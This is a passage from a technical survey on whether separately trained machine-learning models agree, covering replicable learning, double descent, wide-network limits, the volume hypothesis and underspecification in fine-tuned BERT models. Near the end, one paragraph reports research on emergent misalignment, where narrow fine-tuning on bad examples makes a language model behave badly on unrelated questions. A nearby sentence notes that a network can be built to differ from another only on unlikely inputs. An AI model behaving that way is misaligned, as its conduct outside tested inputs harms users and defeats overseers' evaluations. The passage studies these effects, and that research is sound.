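Hopkins and colleagues avoid the impossibility by allowing a few disagreements. A method is (ρ, γ)-approximately replicable if, with a probability of at least 1 − ρ, two runs that share random bits disagree on at most a share γ of inputs. This must hold on every distribution, including those with noisy labels. For a class with VC dimension d, they give a method that reaches error α in the realisable case, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

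n = O( (d + ln(1/min(ρ, δ))) / (ρ² · min(α, γ)) )

examples. Ordinary learning needs about (d + ln(1/δ))/α. For a fixed ρ, and γ no smaller than α, both sample sizes grow in proportion to d/α. The factor 1/ρ² can still be large, and is 100 when ρ is 0.1.

The method finds the lowest training error that any function in the class can reach and compares it with a random cutoff that both runs share. If the error is above the cutoff, the method labels every input positive. Otherwise it returns a function with the lowest training error. If both runs return such a function, both functions are accurate, so by the triangle inequality they agree on nearly all inputs. The factor 1/ρ² comes from making the errors in both runs fall on the same side of the cutoff. If the labels always followed some function in the class, the cutoff test would be unnecessary, and agreement would follow from accuracy alone,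 as it does for the midpoint learner.

Noisy labels make the problem harder because two equally good thresholds can be far apart. Hopkins and colleagues divide the training inputs, in order, into equal groups and consider only the thresholds between groups. They use shared random bits to choose among those with low training error. Two runs usually choose the same boundary, such as the one after the 40th group. The exact thresholds differ slightly because the samples differ, but few inputs fall between them. The sample size is about 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

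Average agreement does not help someone whose input is near the change point. To achieve pointwise replicability, Hopkins and colleagues train many classifiers on separate samples and compute the fraction that label a given input positive. They label the input positive if this fraction exceeds a random cutoff that both runs use for that input. At the change point, each run's fraction is about one half, so two runs disagree only if the cutoff falls in the narrow gap between their fractions. Common inputs need separate treatment because an unlucky cutoff for one of them could cause many errors.

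Runs can even produce identical outputs if they share some unlabelled inputs as well as random bits. For thresholds, the shared inputs give the runs a common list of places to put the threshold. About d/α shared inputs are enough, along with d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples that the runs do not share. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes that relaxed definitions of this kind make the amount of data needed depend on the VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension.

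All these methods rely on shared randomness and special procedures, and Eaton and colleagues say replicable algorithms are often impractical. They derive their own bounds from the midpoint identity, which requires no shared randomness.

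## Networks made wider and wider

Ordinary training runs share no random bits, but they can still agree if the networks are wide, meaning that each layer has many units. This is surprising because wide networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training set exactly. Extra weights increase the number of functions that fit, and the random-label experiment implies that those functions can differ greatly on new inputs. The doubling bound limits disagreement between networks close to the best loss for their size, but it doesn't show whether training reaches such networks. The agreement is partly explained by implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to pick some of the functions that fit the data over others. In a linear model, we can calculate its effect on agreement exactly.

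### A linear model with more weights than examples

Suppose a model has d weights and predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the d numbers in its input. These numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning no direction is favoured. The mean squared disagreement D between two models is therefore the squared distance between their weight vectors. The correct answer is w*·x for some unknown w*. There are n training examples, and n is less than d, so infinitely many weight vectors fit them all.

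1. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. The weights can therefore move only in the n directions that the training inputs span.
2. In those directions, the examples determine the weights completely, so training brings them to their values in w*.
3. In the other d − n directions, the weights keep their starting values.
4. The n directions are random, so on average they contain a share n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector.

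Two runs on the same examples that start from w₀ and w₀′ therefore end up differing only in the directions that the data do not touch. On average,

D = (1 − n/d) · ‖w₀ − w₀′‖².

Adding weights increases the share of the initial squared difference that remains after training. That share is half when there are twice as many weights as examples, and 99% when there are 100 times as many.

Two runs that start at zero and train on the same examples compute the same function on every possible input, because gradient descent takes both to the shortest weight vector that fits those examples. Every other fitting vector also has a part in the directions that training leaves unchanged, which only adds length. This preference for the shortest vector is an implicit bias, because the training loss doesn't penalise length.

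With fresh examples, each run learns the part of w* that lies in its own n directions. That part has an average squared length of (n/d)‖w*‖². The average of the learned vectors over all samples is (n/d)w*, which has a squared length of (n/d)²‖w*‖². Subtracting the second from the first gives the variance, and two runs disagree by twice the variance:

D = 2(n/d)(1 − n/d) · ‖w*‖².

The disagreement between runs is largest at d = 2n, where it equals half the squared length of the target, ‖w*‖². At d = 100n it is only 0.02‖w*‖², so the runs agree closely. But each run has a mean squared error of 0.99‖w*‖², only 1% lower than that of a model that always predicts zero. The runs agree because both have learned almost nothing, as with the small stacks of useless models in the earlier regression example.

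### Noisy labels and double descent

If each training answer also contains random noise with variance σ², a model with more weights than examples fits the noise too. On average, this adds σ²n/(d − n − 1) to its excess risk when d is greater than n + 1. With fewer weights than examples, least squares cannot fit every answer exactly, but the noise still adds an average of σ²d/(n − d − 1) when d is less than n − 1. Two runs on fresh samples have independent noise, so D grows by twice these amounts. The table uses 100 examples, a target of length 1 and σ² = 0.25.

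| Weights (d) | D without noise | D with noise | Excess risk with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 0.17 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The formulas have no finite value around d = n. At d = n, exactly one weight vector fits the examples, and it reproduces all their noise. The training inputs usually vary very little in some direction, so fitting even a little noise there requires a huge weight. With many more weights than examples, a much shorter vector can fit them.

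Researchers call the resulting curve double descent. Test error first falls as a model becomes large enough to represent the target, rises to a peak at the size where the model can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. In the table, the second fall ends near d = 200, because each extra weight here comes with a new input direction that the examples give little information about.

Larger models do much better if the useful directions are few and strong. Suppose 10 features with variance 1 determine the correct answer, and each input also has a million irrelevant features whose variances add up to 10. With 1,000 noisy examples, the shortest exact fit stores most of the noise in the irrelevant features. Each training input has its own pattern across these features, so the model can reproduce that input's noise without disturbing its other predictions. On a fresh input, the stored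 noise adds only about 0.001σ² of variance and errors in the 10 useful weights add about 0.01σ², so two runs disagree by roughly 0.02σ². This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. The regression problem that Zhou and colleagues used to study uniform convergence has the same form.

### The kernel limit

A very wide neural network can behave as if it were linear in its weights. With the standard scaling of the weights, so many of them contribute to the output that each needs to change only slightly during training. The network's output at an input x is then close to f₀(x), its output at random initialisation, plus a linear function of the changes in the weights.

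The slopes of f₀ with respect to the weights act as fixed features of the input. The kernel K(x, x′), which is the inner product of these slopes at two inputs, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel becomes the same for every random start and stops changing during training. Full training under squared error then gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

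where X and y are the training inputs and answers. This is regression with a fixed kernel, plus whatever remains of the initial function.

Two runs on the same data have the same kernel K but different initial outputs f₀, so infinite width alone does not make them agree. Suppose training changes only the last layer and there is one training example. Let K be 1 between an input and itself, and ρ between the training input and a new one. If the initial outputs have variance 1, the two trained networks have a mean squared disagreement of 2(1 − ρ²) on the new input. This is 0.38 for ρ = 0.9, and 2 for ρ = 0, the same as before training. If both networks start with outputs of zero, they learn the same function, as in the linear model.

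In the kernel limit, the network cannot adapt its features to the task. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which this limit failed to account for the behaviour of practical deep networks.

### The feature-learning limit

The mean-field limit scales the output differently from the kernel limit. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has N units, each making a random contribution with variance 1 to the initial output. The kernel limit divides the sum of these contributions by √N, so the initial function has variance 1 at every width. The mean-field limit divides the sum by N, so the variance is 1/N and the initial function approaches zero as the network widens.

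The units' contributions must then be coordinated to produce an output of ordinary size, and training has to change the features the units respond to. With very many units, the output depends only on their overall distribution. Random differences between individual units average out, so the learned function becomes deterministic for a given sequence of training data and a fixed training time. At large finite widths, the variance from the random start is roughly proportional to 1/N, so doubling the width roughly halves it.

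Vyas and colleagues tested how well this describes real networks, using a version of the scaling called maximal update parameterisation. They trained ResNets on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5m, a version of CIFAR-10 enlarged to 5 million images, and transformers on text. Most runs used each example only once, which prevented memorisation.

The loss curves of sufficiently wide networks nearly coincided. On CIFAR-5m, a width of 128 channels was enough for this to hold over a full pass through the data. ImageNet needed about 512 channels for four passes with heavily altered images, and the text dataset Wikitext-103 needed a width of around 4,000. For comparison, GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

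Vyas and colleagues also measured, on individual test examples, how far each network's score for the correct answer was from the widest network's score. The root mean squared distance shrank steadily as width increased. By the triangle inequality, two networks within r of the widest one are within 2r of each other on these scores. Hidden-layer activity and the transformers' attention patterns also became more alike, which is evidence that the networks were similar internally too.

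Agreement lasted longer in wider networks but eventually weakened on the harder tasks. Part of the gap between narrow and wide networks was variance between random starts, which averaging the outputs of several networks removes. The rest was an error that narrow networks shared, and a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones. Averaging hardly improved the loss of the widest networks, so by the cross-entropy version of the midpoint identity, the networks in an ensemble gave nearly the same probabilities.

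The results were different when networks made repeated passes over a fixed dataset. With 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the networks' tiny remaining training losses did not converge as width increased. On test images, both the variance and the shared error approached zero, which Vyas and colleagues describe as benign overfitting. When they used 50,000 images and corrupted half of the labels, the differences between widths were larger, and the variance was much greater than with clean labels. Test performance showed double descent during training, and some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wide ones. Increasing width therefore does not guarantee that networks will agree when labels are noisy and training is long.

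### What an infinitely wide network can learn

In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) asked whether infinite width changes which tasks a network can learn. Their inputs are strings of b bits, all equally likely, and the correct answers are numbers between −1 and 1. The networks have a fixed depth and a bounded, smooth enough activation function. The learner is Bayesian, which means it draws all the weights at random, with a probability that favours low training loss, instead of running gradient descent.

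They prove that, under mean-field scaling, these three statements are equivalent:

- an infinitely wide network can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples;
- a network of polynomial width can do so;
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the answers with an error that tends to zero.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of b. For b = 100, b³ is a million, while the number of possible inputs is about 10³⁰.

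In their proof, Vaintrob and Hänni measure a task's complexity by how rarely a random network solves it. If a random network of width N is accurate with probability about e^(−Ns), then s is the complexity, which they call the reduced entropy. If a small network is accurate, s is small, because a wide network can contain many slightly noisy copies of each of the small network's units, and random weights produce such copies often enough. Conversely, if s is small, a polynomial number of units sampled from the infinite network can reproduce its output.

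In the kernel limit, an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method. Small networks can compute parity rules like those Gastpar and colleagues studied, but Vaintrob and Hänni note that kernel methods provably need more than a polynomial number of examples to learn them. Infinite width can therefore be harmless or severely limit what a network can learn, depending on how the weights scale with width.

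For a learnable task, the theorem implies that accurate networks of finite and infinite width produce similar outputs on average. If each has a mean squared error of at most ε, the earlier bound for accurate models limits their mean squared disagreement to 4ε. The proof also shows that some polynomial-width network computes nearly the same function as an accurate infinite-width solution, matching its output to within a small tolerance on all 2^b inputs. But the proof constructs this network from the infinite one, so a separately trained network need not match the infinite one on every input.

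The infinite-width limit may also be a mixture of several solutions. If so, the learned function is deterministic only once we know which solution the run has reached. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training finds the Bayesian solution, or that their polynomial bounds, whose exponents grow with depth, are small enough to be useful.

### Randomly sampled networks that fit the data

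Implicit bias would matter less if most weight settings that fit the training data gave similar functions, an idea called the volume hypothesis. Researchers can test this by drawing weights at random until some fit every training example, then comparing the resulting networks with ones trained by gradient descent. If the random networks predict as well as the trained ones, gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

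In the linear model, gradient descent from a random Gaussian start gives exactly the same distribution of models as drawing Gaussian weights until they fit. Both procedures fix the weights in the n directions that the data determine and leave the rest random. Starting gradient descent at zero instead gives the shortest weight vector that fits, which has half the mean squared error of a sampled fit if random weights have the same average squared length as the target. Linear models therefore give no support for the volume hypothesis when the inputs are isotropic.

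Neural networks have a redundancy that linear models lack. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Functions that need few units therefore correspond to many more weight settings than functions that need all of them. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this redundancy to prove that weights sampled at random from those that fit the training data usually generalise well if some narrow network labels every input correctly.

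Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as this narrow one, the teacher. Sampling is likely to find a fit within roughly 1/p draws, so it in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance. The bound for finite lists then applies. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the sampled network has a risk below ε if the number of training examples is at least

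( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε.

Suppose a ReLU network has 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, and a teacher network with five hidden units gives the correct labels. A random network copies the teacher if it has the right values for five units' incoming weights and biases (105 numbers), all 1,000 outgoing weights and the output bias. The other 20,895 numbers can take any value. If p is the probability that a random network copies the teacher, ln(1/p) is therefore at most 1,106 × ln 16, or about 3,070. For a risk of 5% with 95% confidence, 62,000 examples are enough, whereas the bound that counts every weight requires about 1.2 million. Two networks sampled in this way would disagree on at most 10% of fresh inputs.

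Each additional hidden unit adds only one number to the count, so the guarantee weakens slowly as the network widens. Its main assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that, for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with two-bit weights, their bound would match an error of 30% if there were a perfect teacher with about 241,000 weights, but nobody knows whether there is one.

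In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how often training and random sampling produce each function. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to every image or text in a test set. For each two-label task, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each fit the training set, counted how often each function appeared, and estimated how often random sampling would produce it. The two frequencies were strongly correlated across several architectures and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews.

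Under random sampling, the probabilities of different functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions tended to be simple and accurate. Gradient descent mostly found functions from this small group. This concentration would make separate runs agree. If one function appears in 30% of runs, for example, at least 9% of pairs of runs label the whole test set identically. However, Mingard and colleagues calculated the sampling probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

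### What gradient descent adds

Direct sampling avoids that approximation but is feasible only for tiny training sets, because a random guesser labels even 16 two-class images correctly only about once in 65,000 tries. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) sampled 2,000 small image networks that fit 16 handwritten zeros and sevens, and trained another 2,000 by stochastic gradient descent. The sampled networks had an average test accuracy of 82.8%.

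The accuracy of the trained networks depended on how large their starting weights were. Accuracy was 83.6%, almost the same as for sampled networks, with the large starting weights used in an earlier study that supported the volume hypothesis. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network fits the labels, and training effectively stops. With standard starting weights, average accuracy rose to 96.3%. Two networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them misclassifies, so pairs of sampled networks could disagree on at most 34% of test images on average, compared with at most 7.4% for pairs of networks trained from standard starting weights.

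Peleg and Hein also varied the width. Wider networks were more accurate when trained by gradient descent, but width hardly changed the accuracy of sampled networks, so its benefit in these experiments came from training. Extra depth made sampled networks less accurate, and trained networks either became less accurate too or stayed about the same.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across three architectures and two datasets. They used networks in which each weight is +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. A random guesser would label 600 such images correctly only once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries, so instead of sampling directly, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They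 did this with a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and favours combinations it has rarely visited. The result may explain why earlier experiments disagreed, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while the experiments that supported the hypothesis with volume estimates used many more.

Even with the amount of data fixed, width and depth can have opposite effects. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that represent a hidden matrix as a product of other matrices and recover it from a limited number of measurements. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of its entries. They proved that, as these networks widen, a sampled fit becomes no better on unmeasured combinations of entries than random weights that ignore the data. In the wide limit, the entries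 of a random product become independent Gaussian numbers, so measuring some combinations gives no information about the others. Sampling then behaves as it does in the isotropic linear model. But gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix in a case covered by earlier theory.

Greater depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the hidden matrix also has rank one, a sampled fit to suitable measurements recovers it with probability approaching 1 as depth increases. The depth theorem requires linear networks and an extra normalisation of the random weights, and neither theorem covers ReLU networks.

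Their result for wide networks differs from Vaintrob and Hänni's, in which infinitely wide sampled networks learn well, because the two use different scalings. Alexander and colleagues draw weights that give the product entries of ordinary size at any width, so random weights can fit the measurements without coordination between units. Under Vaintrob and Hänni's mean-field scaling, random outputs shrink towards zero as the network widens, and only coordinated units can fit the data. A random draw that fits is then far more likely to use a structure that reduces entropy only slightly.

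## Fine-tuned language models with equal scores and different behaviour on new inputs

The results on wide networks, like most of the earlier ones, concern inputs from the training distribution. Experiments with language models show how little we can infer from such results about other inputs. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed can leave the test score almost unchanged but alter how the model handles a whole type of sentence.

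### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

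On 9,815 new pairs produced in the same way as the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. (The larger BERT that Jordan fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases was much less consistent, even on matched data.) On average, two of the 100 models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Their disagreement rate of 6.9% is less than half their error rate of about 16%, whereas the two rates were nearly equal for retrained ResNets. The calibration theorem therefore implies that the 100 models can't be collectively well calibrated. All 100 were wrong on the same 526 pairs.

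McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to separate word overlap from sentence structure. One pair is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Because the two sentences contain the same words, a model that relies on overlap will label the first as implying the second, while a model that uses sentence structure will not. In MNLI, pairs with high overlap are usually implications, so both strategies work on most of the training data.

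On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would give 50%. The worst model answered "implies" for every swapped pair and the best for only a third, so the two disagreed on about 66% of the pairs. When the first sentence contained a distracting phrase, as in "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. But on passive sentences, all 100 models scored between 0% and 4%.

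*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same models. The models that did relatively well on sentence pairs with overlapping words and those that relied on overlap occupied separate low-loss regions of weight space. The overlap bias also appears in newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a prompted Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights scored 98.9% on HANS pairs where the first sentence implies the second, and 42.3% on the others.

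### Why no bound is violated

Let A be a set of inputs with probability p, and suppose that two classifiers give the same label to every input outside A. Then

|R(f₁) − R(f₂)| ≤ p,

and their disagreement rate is also at most p, whatever they do inside A.

If p = 0.1% and one classifier is right on all of A while the other is wrong on all of it, their risks differ by 0.1 percentage points. A matched test set of 9,815 pairs would contain about 10 examples from A, so the two scores would typically differ by about 0.1 points. That difference is too small to detect, because at 84% accuracy the standard error of a score on this test set is almost 0.4 points. Comparing the classifiers' labels directly would not make the difference obvious either, because two fine-tuned BERTs already disagree on about 680 of the pairs.

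Even a tight generalisation bound has the same limitation. If it guarantees a risk of at most ε, the error rate inside A is at most ε/p, where p is the probability of A, because errors there contribute p times that rate to the risk. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% on a set with probability 0.1% would therefore require a risk bound of 0.01%. The BERT models' error of 16% is consistent with their being wrong on every input in A.

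Nobody knows how often the sources of MNLI would produce a swapped pair. If a kind of input has probability zero, no statement about risk restricts what a model does with it. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) notes that bounding error on a changed distribution is impossible without assumptions. If, for example, no input becomes more than K times as likely as before, error and disagreement can each grow at most K-fold. With K = 10, a disagreement rate of 0.03% could rise to 0.3%. Restricting the distribution to the set A above makes K equal to 1,000.

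It is also possible to build a network deliberately so that it matches another on nearly all likely inputs and differs elsewhere.

The remedy is to test on the new kind of input. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of test examples, so testing a model on 1,000 randomly drawn swapped pairs would estimate its accuracy on such pairs to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But someone has to think of the new kind of input in advance.

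Rare inputs can also become common once a model is in use. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They were similarly accurate on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Training a language model to get high scores from one reward model tended to make the reward models disagree more, because the language model's answers moved away from the reward models' training data.

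### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar risk. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, so early data cannot distinguish the two settings. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. The forecast depends on the fitting procedure's starting values.

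D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data make unavoidable, such as those caused by a misleading clue that improves predictions on the training distribution. Identically trained models should share that kind of failure. By this criterion, the swapped pairs in HANS reveal underspecification, while the passive sentences look more like a shared defect.

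For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The corrupted images have the strongest level of corruption, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
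|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

Scores for ResNet-50 varied about 20 times as much between runs on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and altered contrast had a similar effect on BiT. A run's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. Runs with similar accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. The ResNets' scores on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points, but pairs of them disagreed on 50.9% of its images, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

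D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences where the grammar settles the answer but a model might rely on stereotypes about professions instead. For each model, they measured the correlation between its preferences and the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than earlier work had found between different types of model. A model's correlation had almost no relation to its accuracy on the main task. The random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed to the differences between models.

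Medical models can vary in the same way. Two versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in their training data, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for a fifth type.

Making networks wider does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues analysed very wide networks with random hidden units, training only the output weights. Two such networks had the same risk, but a small shift in all the inputs, chosen to harm one network, roughly tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's.

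### The Rashomon set and its spread

Statisticians have a broader name for the existence of many good models. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term "Rashomon effect" in statistical modelling to Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001 for a set of models with similar error rates. For a class of models H and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

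{ h in H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(h*) + ε },

where h* is the model in H with the lowest training loss.

The size of the set is distinct from how much its models disagree. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists the Rashomon ratio as one measure of size. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures disagreement by ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set give different predictions.

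Ambiguity can be much larger than the disagreement between two typical models. Of the 9,815 matched pairs in the BERT experiment, all 100 models were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. The models therefore disagreed on at least the other 2,763 pairs, or 28%, which is four times the average disagreement between two models. Adding models can raise this figure but not lower it.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing a whole Rashomon set is generally intractable. Retraining with new seeds samples only the part of the set that training tends to reach, so an ambiguity of 28% is a lower bound for any Rashomon set that contains all 100 models. A Rashomon set is defined by loss on the training distribution, so a small ambiguity on matched data does not limit the ambiguity on HANS sentences.

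### When agreement carries over to new data

Behaviour on new data is often more predictable than the BERT experiment suggests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that across many models, accuracy on a shifted dataset usually rises in a straight line with accuracy on the original one. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found the same for agreement between pairs of networks, including pairs with different architectures. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same one:

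Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on original data) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. Two networks that agree on 95% of CIFAR-10 images should therefore agree on about 88.6% of the new ones. Disagreement more than doubles even on this mild shift, but the increase is predictable. The accuracy line, with a = 0.842 and b = −0.216, predicts 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

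Measuring agreement requires no labels, so Baek and colleagues fit the line to agreement and then use it to predict accuracy. Their predictions for CIFAR-10.1 were off by 1.1 percentage points on average. Predictions that assumed error equals disagreement, as in the calibration argument, were off by an average of 6.0 points.

The linear relationship fails on some datasets. R² was above 0.97 for six of the eight main datasets, but on tissue images from different hospitals it was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, and on wildlife camera photographs it was 0.74 and 0.42. Accuracy predictions for these two datasets were off by about 5 points. Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether agreement follows a line before predicting accuracy, because in their experiments either both followed a line or neither did.

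This check isn't always reliable. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that disagreement does not depend on the correct labels. If a shift changes which labels are correct, disagreement can follow a line when risk does not, as in some of the paper's experiments. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models that are more accurate on the original data do worse on the new data.

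*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the method works for fine-tuned models only with the right source of variation between runs, and that randomly initialising the final layer was especially important. McCoy and colleagues varied that layer, and their models' HANS scores still varied widely. The line describes a trend among models of widely different accuracy. It would predict almost the same HANS score for 100 models within 1.2 points of each other, and it doesn't explain why some of them learned to use word order.

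### Transformers trained on ambiguous examples

More recent experiments deliberately use training data that fit two rules equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. The two rules classify the string "())(" differently, because it has two brackets of each kind but is not correctly nested.

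All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers, most networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. With two or three layers, the outcome depended on the training settings and the seed.

A few one-layer networks instead classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the incorrect ones. A network's behaviour on new inputs therefore need not follow any rule that describes its behaviour on familiar ones.

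The composition of the training data can determine how much the seed matters. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each mixture of data. A network that has learned the grammar turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" One that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fit both rules, and every network was 100% accurate on new questions that also fit both.

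The training sets also included statements to copy. When none of these had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all of them had one, the networks strongly favoured the rule. With mixtures, some runs settled at 0% accuracy on the separating sentences, some at 100%, and others kept fluctuating during training. Better coverage in the training data can make runs agree on new inputs, but researchers cannot tell from equal test scores that it is needed.

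Models with equal scores can also behave differently on longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers were trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do related tasks on longer ones. Five runs on the same data were all reliable up to 16 digits, but their accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits varied greatly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs tend to form separate groups of successes and failures on longer inputs, so the average over seeds may not match the performance of any actual run.

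The size of the effect varies widely, even within one study. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), six seeds of one configuration had accuracies between 14% and 86% on questions outside the training distribution. The range was 96% to 100% when the loss was computed only on the answers instead of on every token. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld one logical rule at a time from training. Three seeds scored 37.0%, 47.6% and 78.6% on one withheld rule, but between 70.4% and 75.2% on another.

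Variation between seeds can also distort comparisons between training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a language model's fine-tuning, changing only the seed, and tested the resulting models on the same 1,000 questions. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual margin of error for a test of that size (±3.4 points), which accounts only for the choice of questions.

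Some behaviour outside the training data is harder to change. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules to find runs that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This result is consistent with a shared defect, but better-behaved solutions may exist that the search over schedules missed.

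## Large language models from different runs and developers

McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained model, so their differences came from a short final stage of training. Repeating the pretraining on the same text tests a much stronger claim, made by James Betker in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), that models trained on one dataset all converge "to the same point" if they have enough weights and training time. In his view, the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and the architecture, optimiser and training settings affect only how efficiently the model learns it.

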